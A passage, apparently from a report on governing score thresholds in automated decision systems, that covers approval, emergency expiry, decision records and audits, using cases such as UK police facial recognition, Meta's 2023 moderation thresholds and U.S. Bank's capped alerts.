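A request should be in writing and give the reason for the change, the number of changed cases, the groups they come from, the effect on the caseworkers' queue and the expected cost. The impact calculation for the move from 90 to 80 supplies most of this. The request should also name whoever gains from the change, because that person shouldn't approve it.

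At the invented agency, the manager with the savings target gains from flagging more claims, while the head of the review team gains from flagging fewer, since the queue gets shorter. An approver outside both teams is better placed to judge, but independence alone isn't enough. American bank regulators call the ideal form of review "effective challenge". Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it requires people with the expertise to find a problem, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get the problem fixed. A junior analyst who checks a director's figures may have the expertise and independence but is unlikely to have the standing and influence.

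A third person should enter the new threshold, and the software should accept it only if it matches a recorded approval. Otherwise an engineer can bypass the procedure by changing the threshold as a favour.

The seniority of the approver should depend on the tier and on whether the change leaves anyone less protected, either by removing a check or by exposing more people to a harmful error. Both raising and lowering a threshold can reduce protection. Lowering the agency's threshold from 90 to 80 exposes another 1,550 legitimate claimants a month to possible suspension. In Allegheny County, raising the threshold would let child welfare workers close more cases without a supervisor's approval.

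| | Nobody loses protection | Somebody loses protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | A manager from another team | A director with no stake in the result |
| Critical tier | A director with no stake in the result | The chief executive or board, after an independent analyst's written opinion and notice to the regulator |

Many changes protect some people and expose others. A higher face-matching threshold, for example, spares innocent people from suspicion but may leave some crimes unsolved. The agency should use the right-hand column whenever any group loses protection, because the person requesting the change will emphasise the group that gains. Most changes in the critical tier will then go to the top of the organisation. That seems tolerable for a benefits agency, which should need only a few such changes a year.

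### Deciding in advance when to reverse

When the board approves a change, it should specify how the change will start and which results will end it. Suppose the agency's caseworkers improve and now catch 95% of wrong flags, while still clearing 10% of frauds. Lowering the threshold to 80 would then save about £220,000 a month, and the board approves the change for three months in a random tenth of the cases it affects.

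At full scale, the change would stop being worthwhile at about 122 wrongful suspensions a month. That is equivalent to about 37 over a three-month trial covering a tenth of the cases. The board can therefore order the threshold returned to 90 as soon as a senior caseworker, rechecking every suspension in the trial, has found 37 wrongful ones. The caseworker should have about 48 suspensions to recheck each month, which would take roughly 24 hours.

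If the caseworkers catch 95%, they will wrongly suspend about 23 people over the three months, so bad luck is unlikely to end the trial. If they still catch only 70%, they will wrongly suspend about 46 in the first month, and the trial will stop within weeks.

Fixing the limit beforehand matters because almost any result gives somebody a reason to complain. The review team will notice a longer queue at once, and the fraud team will notice extra frauds. People who wrongly lose money may take months to appeal, if they appeal at all. Without an agreed limit, the decision will probably favour whichever group complains first.

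### The Police National Database

In late 2024, British police raised and then lowered the threshold for matching suspects with custody photographs in the Police National Database. An upgrade in 2021 had increased correct matches sevenfold, but Home Office tests the following year found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

The government commissioned independent tests in the winter of 2023. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the draft result that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold but reversed the change after the share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14%.

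Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports the police inspectorate's account, in which the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting again later that month. In both accounts, the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

In documents giving its reasons, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

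The forces had a point, because some of the leads that disappeared in 2024 would have been correct. According to the Home Office, when a suspect's photograph is in the database, the system returns it in more than 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.9, the figure was 91.9%. Outsiders cannot compare the settings more closely because the Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold police now use.

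The fall in possible matches couldn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. To find out, the council could have taken a few hundred searches that returned a match only at the lower setting and had investigators determine whether each match was the person in the picture. The inspectorate later found that forces "couldn’t clearly show performance improvements" from such searches and often lacked the information to judge how much they helped.

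Police chiefs and the Home Office relied on trained operators and investigating officers to catch the false matches. Police treat a match as intelligence, which can suggest a line of inquiry but can't prove who someone is. The Home Office said these safeguards had always been in place and that police had reissued their training and guidance after the tests.

But no one had shown that these checks worked well enough to make up for the lower threshold, which also gave operators many more lookalikes to reject.

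Critics objected to the reversal on principle. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, said that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Liberty (2025), a civil rights organisation, called it "deeply troubling" that police continued to roll out a system they knew to be biased. The principle means that the police should have had to justify the lower setting with evidence of crimes solved, but it doesn't determine which threshold to use, since victims of crime have rights too.

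The police also made the decision largely out of public view. Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024 and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" not to have been told earlier, despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, described the bias as "concerning".

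If the council had told the regulator in September 2024, it would not have had to wait for permission, but it would have had to explain the reversal to someone who gained nothing from extra leads. Instead, the bodies that wanted the leads complained to their own council, which restored the leads.

### What the inspection found

The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to examine the searches and, in particular, whether the bias had affected anyone. Its November 2026 report casts doubt on the human checks, because investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action. Less experienced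 investigators, who often understood the technology's limits less well, were also more likely to request searches.

A Home Office survey published at the same time gives further reason to doubt that reissued training is an adequate substitute for a safer threshold. Nearly two-thirds of the database users who answered could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, and roughly a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence. Only 779 people answered, 13% of those eligible, so these proportions may not hold for all users.

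Forces were also supposed to audit 1% of their searches. Only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had done so, and 22 had sent in no return or an incomplete one.

The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. As of November 2025, the NPCC's documents recorded no reports of such arrests from database searches, but that is weak reassurance when forces keep poor records. Wrongful arrests after facial recognition have happened. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he says he has never visited. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, says he was held for nine hours. A careful human check should have prevented that arrest, though a higher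 threshold might not have.

In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS outlined 16 recommendations on subjects including national standards, supervision and training for investigators. It credited the police with taking steps against bias but wanted more done to prevent wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch replied that police should not keep using the algorithm at "biased settings" in the meantime.

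The Home Office expects a replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, to remove most of the problem. It planned to begin operational tests in early 2026, but the algorithm had not yet arrived when the inspectorate reported. The inspectorate wants the national facial recognition system, which will use the algorithm, to be in place by December 2027. If it takes that long, the temporary problem that police accepted in 2024 will have lasted three years.

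A newer algorithm can return more correct matches at a threshold that treats groups alike. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the existing supplier, Cognitec, had also released newer versions that it describes as more accurate and less biased. Upgrading might have spared the police from choosing between investigative leads and fairness, but they would still have needed to test the new version.

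A replacement algorithm still needs a controlled threshold. Even Idemia's algorithm may perform differently across groups at some settings, since the laboratory's report discusses differences between groups in false matches at thresholds below 3052 and in correct matches above 3981. Approval of the new algorithm should include a permitted range of thresholds, or forces could lower the setting and bring the bias back.

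Until then, the police could use the higher threshold for most searches and allow the lower one for the most serious crimes. A second operator who hadn't seen the first one's conclusion could check each match. This would keep some of the most valuable leads and expose far fewer people to false ones.

### Lowering the threshold for live cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone it matches. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. Each force chooses its own threshold, and the written rules differ between forces.

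| Force | Usual threshold | Written position on lower settings |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 0.64 since July 2024 | Describes 0.6 as the minimum it has worked at |
| South Wales Police | 0.64 | Allowed "with a full rationale" in the application |
| Suffolk Police | 0.55 | Allowed if someone can justify it to the authorising officer |

The first two entries come from Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* and the third from PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*. Suffolk uses different software with a different scale, so its figure doesn't mean that it is less strict. Essex also used that software at a threshold of 0.55 but paused its deployments after two studies it had commissioned reached different conclusions about bias.

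South Wales requires reasons but doesn't say which reasons would be good enough. Suffolk gives the example of lowering the threshold immediately after a terrorist attack to look for the suspects in the area, because of the continuing threat to the public. That is a sensible exception, since missing a suspect could lead to deaths and a mistaken stop usually lasts minutes. But Suffolk's wording also covers less urgent cases, and neither force's rule, as worded, sets a minimum threshold or an end date.

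The lowest value matters because bias can appear after a small reduction in the threshold. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, false matches increased at 0.58 and 0.56 in the 2023 tests of the Metropolitan Police's software, and a statistically significant imbalance between demographic groups began to appear. Anyone who proposes lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.56 should therefore have to address that imbalance in their rationale. A better rule would let the authorising officer go down to 0.6 for a single deployment and require approval from a chief officer outside the operation for anything lower.

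No national body is currently well placed to enforce such a rule. PoliticsHome reports that the Home Office keeps no record of each force's settings because the forces publish them. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body would be well suited to set minimum thresholds and to receive notice whenever a force goes below them.

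### Emergency changes and Meta's thresholds in 2023

Emergencies sometimes justify changing a threshold before anyone can complete a full analysis. If the invented agency discovers a new kind of fraud in claims that score 85 to 89, a duty manager should be able to lower the threshold to 85 that evening, with the agreement of a second manager from outside the fraud team. The software should return the threshold to 90 automatically after, say, five working days. Only the usual approver should be able to extend the change, after seeing the first results.

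An emergency change has to expire automatically because returning to normal rarely feels urgent. The people who remember why they made the change move on to other work, and anyone who proposes ending it takes the blame if fraud then rises. An emergency change can send more claims to caseworkers, but it should never remove the human review gate.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a temporary change of this kind after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It lowered the confidence scores at which its software automatically removed posts from Israel and Gaza under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and harassment. The company wanted to remove dangerous posts that its reviewers had no time to examine. The lower thresholds also made the software more likely to remove posts that broke no rules.

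In November an Instagram user posted a video showing people, including children, injured or dead after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video based on a classifier's score, then rejected the user's appeal on the same basis. No person looked at the video at either stage.

The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen after the Board took up the case. In December 2023 the Board overturned the original removal and found that too little human oversight of automated moderation during a crisis can suppress speech of great public interest. It thought the lower threshold might have made the problem worse. It also noted that by 11 December, two months after the attack, Meta had not returned its thresholds to their previous levels.

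Meta had a good reason to act quickly, since incitement can lead to violence within hours, but the design of its change was much weaker. A lower removal threshold produces more mistakes, so human review of appeals became more important, yet Meta let the same classifier decide both the removal and the appeal. If it lacked the staff to review every appeal, it could have put uncertain videos behind a warning screen instead of removing them. It should also have set a date on which the old thresholds would return unless a senior official renewed the change.

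### What American bank guidance covers

Bank regulators have long supervised models, but their guidance does not fit thresholds well. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance for models since 2011. The new guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. Effective challenge remains central, from a model's development to monitoring once it is in use.

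SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity. SR 26-2 also excludes deterministic rules and software with no such theories "underpinning their design or use".

Whether this definition covers a cut-off depends on how one reads it. "Review every claim that scores 90 or more" is a simple deterministic rule. On a narrow reading, the guidance covers the score but covers the threshold only if a statistical theory supports it. The threshold would then be covered if someone derived it from error costs and probabilities of fraud, but not if they chose 90 because it produced a manageable number of claims. It would be perverse for the guidance to cover the carefully chosen threshold and leave out the arbitrary one.

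The cut-off is better read as part of how the bank uses the model. The guidance covers model use as well as design, and it warns that a sound model can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. It also lists "parameter values", which could include a default threshold, among the supplier products that banks should validate. On this reading, the guidance covers a cut-off applied to a fraud score but not a rule that flags every transfer above $10,000, unless a statistical analysis produced the $10,000 figure. A bank can avoid the argument by putting all its thresholds under the same controls.

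SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and banks that ignore it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. New York's Part 504, by contrast, is a binding rule that requires banks to document the thresholds they use to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin to SR 26-2, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, where a cut-off often determines who gets a loan.

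Regulators argue for flexibility because banks differ, and a small model with little effect doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that runs a major business. That is a reasonable basis for deciding how much analysis to do, but a less convincing one for deciding how independent the approval must be, because a bank's managers have the most to gain from approving their own changes when the stakes are high.

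The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. These precautions are also useful for an emergency threshold, but SR 26-2 doesn't list an expiry date among them. Meta's experience suggests that an expiry date is the precaution most likely to be missed.

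### Approving changes in advance

American medical-device regulation is stricter but can still allow quick changes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan.

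Suppose a company sells software that alerts doctors to possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to move the alert threshold within a stated range, but only if tests on new scans show that the software still detects at least 95% of strokes and doesn't exceed a fixed rate of false alarms.

The invented agency could adopt a similar plan for thresholds from 88 to 92. Before lowering the threshold, the fraud team would have to show from a random sample that at least 48% of the added claims were fraudulent, and show that the caseworkers had time to review them. With the agency's present figures, a move to 88 would fail both tests, because only 40% of the added claims are fraudulent and reviewing 1,300 claims would take 650 hours when the caseworkers have 600. The team would learn this from its own sample, without involving the board.

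The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the developer did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. An organisation that makes such a modification to a system it bought takes on the developer's legal duties if the system remains high-risk.

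Changing a threshold may or may not count as a substantial modification. If the developer of the agency's software had assessed it for thresholds from 80 to 95, a move from 90 to 80 would not count, even if it harmed many people. If the developer had assessed it only for referring claims to caseworkers, adding automatic refusal at 98 probably would count, because it changes the system's purpose and removes human oversight. The definition leaves a lot to judgment in cases between these two. The Act also lets the developers of most systems for benefits and employment carry out the assessment themselves, so a developer could avoid the rule by planning for a very wide range of thresholds, without any outsider questioning it.

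The FDA's arrangement seems the better model for the critical tier, because someone outside the company approves the range and the tests before the company relies on them. It is also more expensive, and a local council that uses a score to prioritise noise complaints would waste money by copying it.

### Speed against control

Slow authorisation can do harm. Fraudsters change their methods within days, and a biased threshold can stay in force after tests have exposed the bias. Staff may also work around a slow procedure, for example by capping the number of flags instead of asking to raise the threshold.

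A simple comparison helps decide when to act before the analysis is complete. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed change is a good one, *G* the monthly gain if it is, and *B* the monthly loss if it isn't. If the analysis would take *t* months, and a bad change made without it would last *T* months before anyone noticed, acting without analysis is better only when

*p* × *G* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T*.

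Suppose that moving the threshold from 90 to 80 would gain £700,000 a month with perfect reviewers but lose £1.7 million a month with the present ones. If the analysis takes one month and a bad change would last six, the agency should skip the analysis only if it is at least 94% sure that the change is good. Few managers could honestly claim to be that sure about a range of scores nobody has examined.

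The agency could instead make the change at once, do the analysis while it is in force, and end the change after the month unless the analysis supports it. *T* then equals *t*, and the required confidence falls to about 71%. An expiry date therefore makes quick action reasonable in many more cases, provided the analysis reaches the right answer and the agency can repair the harm done in the meantime. When a wrong decision could make someone lose their home, waiting is usually better even at 71% confidence.

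Anyone can be allowed to return to the last approved threshold without permission if it is still considered safe, as with the agency's trial at 80, because somebody has already examined it. But the agency should treat a return to an earlier threshold, like the police chiefs' reversal in 2024, as a new change if anyone has found a serious fault in that threshold since it was approved.

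## Recording thresholds and auditing them

An agency can return to an earlier threshold only if somebody wrote it down. Suppose the invented agency lowered its threshold from 90 to 80 on a Friday and raised it back to 90 on Monday. Its software would then show only 90, and claimants whose payments stopped over the weekend could never find out why. To prevent this, the agency needs a decision record for every claim, and a threshold register that lists each threshold with its dates, reason, evidence and approver.

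### The decision record

For one refused claim, the decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score and model version | 93, version 4.2 |
| Threshold in force | 90, register entry 11 |
| Reviewer | The caseworker's name |
| Time spent | Opened 10.04, decided 10.52, 31 minutes of active work |
| Evidence seen | Bank statement, weekly pay records from the employer, telephone call with the claimant |
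| Outcome | Refused |
| Reason | The employer paid full-time wages in four weeks for which the claimant declared no earnings |

The software should fill in as much of this record as it can while the caseworker works, because an employee's later account may not match what the system did, as happened in Michigan. The software can store the score without showing it to the caseworker. Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry, so a correction should appear as a new dated line below the original.

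The agency should also keep a shorter record for each of the 99,000 claims it pays automatically each month, with the score, model version, threshold and treatment. Without these records, nobody can test a proposed change on past claims or draw a proper sample of what the model missed. But keeping them means storing about 1.2 million scores a year, mostly for people who did nothing wrong. The agency should limit who can see the scores and delete them once the time for challenges and audits has passed.

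### The threshold register

The register should include requests that the agency turned down. The entry for the manager's proposal to lower the threshold from 90 to 80 could read as follows (the dates are invented).

| Field | Entry 12 |
|---|---|
| Setting | Score at which a claim goes to a caseworker before payment (critical tier) |
| Present and proposed value | 90 and 80 |
| Dates | Requested 2 March 2026, rejected 30 March 2026; 90 remains in force |
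| Requested by | Fraud manager, who has a savings target |
| Reason given | To catch more fraud |
| Changed cases | 2,000 a month, of which about 450 are fraudulent and 1,550 legitimate |
| Evidence | Random sample of 200 changed cases, 45 of them fraudulent (95% interval 17% to 29%); catch rate of 70% on seeded cases |
| Expected effect | 405 more frauds stopped and 465 more people wrongly suspended each month; net cost about £1.7 million a month |
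| Effect on groups | Wrongful suspension of 1.4% of legitimate self-employed claimants and 0.4% of others |
| Effect on reviewers | 12 minutes per claim instead of 36, unless the agency hires more |
| Dissent | The fraud manager objects that the agency will go on paying £900,000 a month to fraudsters in this range |
| Decision | Rejected by the chief executive, after an independent analyst's written opinion |
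| Reconsider when | Seeded cases show a catch rate above 92% and there are enough caseworkers for 3,000 claims |

The manager's objection is fair, and the next person to consider the question should see it. Recording dissent also protects employees who warned against a change that later went wrong. The last line gives the fraud team a goal to work towards. Without a record of the rejection, the manager could wait for a new chief executive and make the same request, presenting only the favourable figures.

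The register also has to cover everything else that counts as a threshold change, from new model versions to caps on flags.

### The reconstruction test

A simple question shows whether the two records work. For any past decision, can an outsider find which threshold applied and who approved it?

Suppose an auditor picks a refusal from 14 months ago. The decision record should contain the score, the model version and the register entry, and the register should contain the approver's name and the evidence. The auditor then checks the software's own log to confirm that the threshold was 90 that day, and runs the stored version of the model on the stored data to see whether the claim still scores 93. An auditor could do this for 20 decisions in a few days. Some of the 20 should be automatic payments, because records of refusals alone don't show who decided that claims could be paid without human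 review.

The agency fails the test if the software keeps only the latest threshold setting, if the old model has been deleted, or if the approver is listed as "the fraud team" rather than a named person. Outsiders can't start this test on the Police National Database because the Home Office and police chiefs won't disclose its current threshold.

Passing shows that the agency can trace its decisions, but it doesn't show that the reasons in the register are true. U.S. Bank kept minutes and memos about its thresholds, and in the most important case the reason in the minutes was false.

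### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

American banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the government. In April 2004 U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the country, began doing this with a commercial program called SearchSpace. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank later added 22 fixed rules, which it called Queries.

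According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, the bank followed the vendor's recommendation and set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert for every score above a chosen level of risk. A customer with a high score could therefore escape investigation because other customers scored higher that month. The monthly number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank also capped alerts from the six Queries that produced the most.

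The caps matched the size of the staff. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32. Its investigators earned less than those at its competitors and often left. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in an internal document that the caps were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a "risk item".

From at least 2007 the bank also ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators examined a sample of the alerts just under the cut-off for several Queries. By October 2009 they had tested 47 alerts, and 17 (36%) had led to a suspicious activity report, although the memo that reported the result gave the rate as 26%. In the memo, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could easily argue for investigating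 more alerts. He asked for a meeting and got no reply. He wrote again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

The results had not improved by November 2011, when the employee who ran the tests said that 30% to 80% of the alerts sampled over the past year had led to a report, depending on the Query. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but didn't have the staff to investigate the extra alerts.

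In April 2012 the bank stopped testing. According to the committee's minutes, a "majority" of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually move above it and be investigated. The analysis behind this claim covered a small sample, in which fewer than half had moved above the threshold, and it ignored the delay before they would be investigated. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it wasn't dealing with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because he knew that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to see them.

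A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket cap. In February 2013 the bank replaced the cap with fixed score thresholds, but set them to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting their monitoring to the size of their staff. Officials set the caps this way but didn't tell the OCC, even when it asked how they managed alerts. In 2013 the new compliance officers prepared a presentation warning the chief executive about the caps, but the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references to the caps. The previous anti-money-laundering officer told another manager that the programme used "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the OCC.

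The practice became known in 2014, after a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the limits. That June a new chief risk officer had the bank hire outside lawyers to investigate, and they reported to the OCC in November.

### What the caps concealed and what they cost

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank reviewed old transactions and filed 2,121 late reports covering about $719 million. Some of these concerned other failings, such as not monitoring Western Union transfers by non-customers. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, attributes 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million to the suppression of alerts. The reviews covered only six-month periods, so the full number of missed reports was probably much higher.

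The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) cites a consultant's estimate that the bank would have filed another 561 reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 alerts instead of cutting it to 500. The consultant also examined accounts that fell below the limits and found no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity in 26 of 68 accounts picked out by Queries and 21 of 97 picked out by Security Blanket.

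In February 2018 the parent company agreed to pay $528 million to defer criminal charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* divides this into a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million OCC penalty. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million on top of the $528 million. A Federal Reserve penalty brought the total to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. Besides the caps, the case covered the Western Union transfers and the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business.

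In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations, citing the capped alerts and the shortage of staff. It had never penalised a bank compliance officer for this kind of failure before. A personal fine of that size may do more to make a senior manager respond to a memo about staffing than a much larger fine on the bank, which its shareholders bear.

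### What an auditor could have seen

An auditor with access to the bank's files could have found the problem years before 2014.

| Date | What the files contained | What it should have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A document linking the alert limits to staffing | Nobody had based the limits on risk |
| 2004–2009 | A fixed monthly number of alerts, which fell by two-thirds as the bank grew | The bank was using a cap |
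| October 2009 | Reports on 17 of 47 alerts below the threshold | The threshold was too high |
| November 2011 | Reports on 30% to 80% of such alerts | The bank had known this for years and not acted |
| April 2012 | The end of testing, with an explanation that the bank's own data contradicted | Someone wanted the results to stop |
| February 2013 | No cap, but still about 500 alerts a month | Someone had chosen the threshold to reproduce the cap |
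| June 2013 | Wire-transfer alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and fewer than 100 reviews | Most alerts led to nothing |

The number of alerts alone would have revealed the cap. With a true threshold, the number of alerts changes from month to month. If it averages 500, chance will typically move it up or down by about 22, and changes in customers' behaviour will move it further. A tool that produces the same round number every month must have a cap.

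After February 2013 the number of alerts varied as it should, so an auditor would have needed to ask how the bank chose its new thresholds. If a register entry had required evidence, someone would have had to write that the threshold was right because it produced about 500 alerts, or invent another reason and sign it.

The OCC saw some of this in 2008 and 2010, when the bank gave it documents with monthly alert targets and the results of below-threshold tests. A high rate of suspicious activity just below a threshold is a warning whatever the reason for the threshold, but the monthly targets alone could pass for a work plan, and the bank withheld their link to staffing. The order against the bank came five years after the second set of documents.

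The bank's decision to stop testing was arguably worse than any of the caps, since it removed the evidence that the caps were wrong. An agency should therefore require the same approval to end a test of a threshold as to change the threshold.

### New York's Part 504

A New York rule, Part 504, deals with thresholds directly. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) proposed it in December 2015 and made it final in June 2016, after investigating several institutions and blaming weaknesses in their monitoring on poor oversight by senior managers. The rule applies to state-chartered banks, licensed branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters. It wouldn't have covered U.S. Bank, which has a national charter. Federal law had never set out the details of a monitoring programme so fully, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification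 of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016).

Under the final text, as published by the legal website Justia, each institution must:

- document its current detection rules and the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them
- keep analysing whether those rules and thresholds are still relevant
- set out who decides what to do about an alert and how they record the decision
- have policies to ensure that changes to the programme are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited".

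The board or senior officers must also certify by 15 April each year that the programme complies. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding* requires them to keep the supporting records for five years.

The proposed rule went further, barring institutions from changing their programmes "to avoid or minimize filing suspicious activity reports", or because they lacked the resources to review the alerts. NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, which marks the differences between the two versions, shows that the department deleted this ban. In its place, the final rule requires an institution that finds a serious weakness to document it and the planned repairs, and to make the document available to the regulator. The department also dropped a warning that an officer who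 filed a false certificate might face criminal penalties, and signatories now certify only to the best of their knowledge.

The ban would have covered almost exactly what U.S. Bank did, but it had two faults. First, nearly every sensible change that removes false alerts also reduces the total number of alerts, so a bank might have avoided good changes for fear that a regulator would misread its motives. Second, a bank that suddenly received twice as many alerts as it could handle would have had to keep its threshold, even if its investigators then had time only to glance at each alert. The invented agency's caseworkers, with 12 minutes per claim, would face the same problem.

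A better rule would let an institution raise a threshold because it lacks staff, but only for a fixed period, and only if it has a hiring plan and keeps sampling the activity it is missing. The final rule comes fairly close to this, since it requires thresholds "designed to detect" suspicious activity and enough funding to run the programme. A permanent cap based on staffing would probably still break it. Its main weakness is that a bank has to document the problem only after admitting it. U.S. Bank's managers knew that staffing determined the caps but didn't tell the OCC.

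Part 504 also requires documentation only of "current" thresholds. A bank could overwrite the document each time a threshold changes and rely on scattered change reports for the history, which would make the reconstruction test hard to pass. The annual certificate doesn't solve this problem. According to Perficient's *Part 504 Compliance Deadline Fast Approaching for BFSI Firms in New York* (2026), institutions must certify even while they are still repairing deficiencies.

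New York's Department of Financial Services has also objected to a threshold because nobody had justified it. In April 2025 Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, agreed to pay the state $40 million over several compliance failures. Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025) reports an allegation that Block automatically stopped bitcoin transfers only when the recipient's wallet had more than 10% exposure to terrorism-related transactions. One of its tools raised no alert below 1% exposure. Comsure's *NYDFS Fines Block $40mm for AML, Cyber and Consumer Protection Deficiencies* quotes the department's view that an alert threshold above 0% is inadequate "without a risk-based analysis supporting that decision". Block told PYMNTS that it did not admit the findings. By the department's reasoning, a register entry with an empty evidence field would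 be a breach even if the threshold turned out to be a good one.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a more technical approach, though its duties on logs won't apply to benefits systems until December 2027. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

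The Act lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. Recording their identities supports the two-person check, because an auditor can see whether two people took part. For a benefits system, the Act doesn't expressly require a log of the threshold, the reviewer's name or the reason for the decision. An organisation could argue that it complies by logging only scores and errors, but it would then struggle to show when someone had changed the system.

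Six months is also far too short for many of these decisions. Michigan finished rechecking its fraud findings two years after it stopped making them automatically, and people sued for years after that. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could meet the Act's minimum and still be unable to tell a claimant in court which threshold had applied. Agencies should keep logs for at least as long as anyone can challenge the decision, and New York's five years is a more sensible starting point.

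### Testing the live system

An auditor should first compare the settings in the live system with the approvals in the register. The auditor needs to read the settings directly, because a manager's spreadsheet may list only what the manager believes they are. The auditor can also check where recent claims were sent. If the register gives a threshold of 90 but claims that scored 87 last Tuesday went to caseworkers, someone has changed the threshold without recording it. A program can run both checks every night and send any mismatch to someone outside the fraud team.

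Auditors should also look for any month when the number of flags jumps without a matching register entry. The agency should use several years of its own figures to decide how large a jump sets off an alarm. If claims were independent, chance alone would rarely move its 1,000 monthly flags by more than about 95, but claims come in surges, which can move the count further. A new fraud or a broken wage feed could also cause a jump, so it doesn't prove that anyone changed a setting, but somebody should have to explain it.

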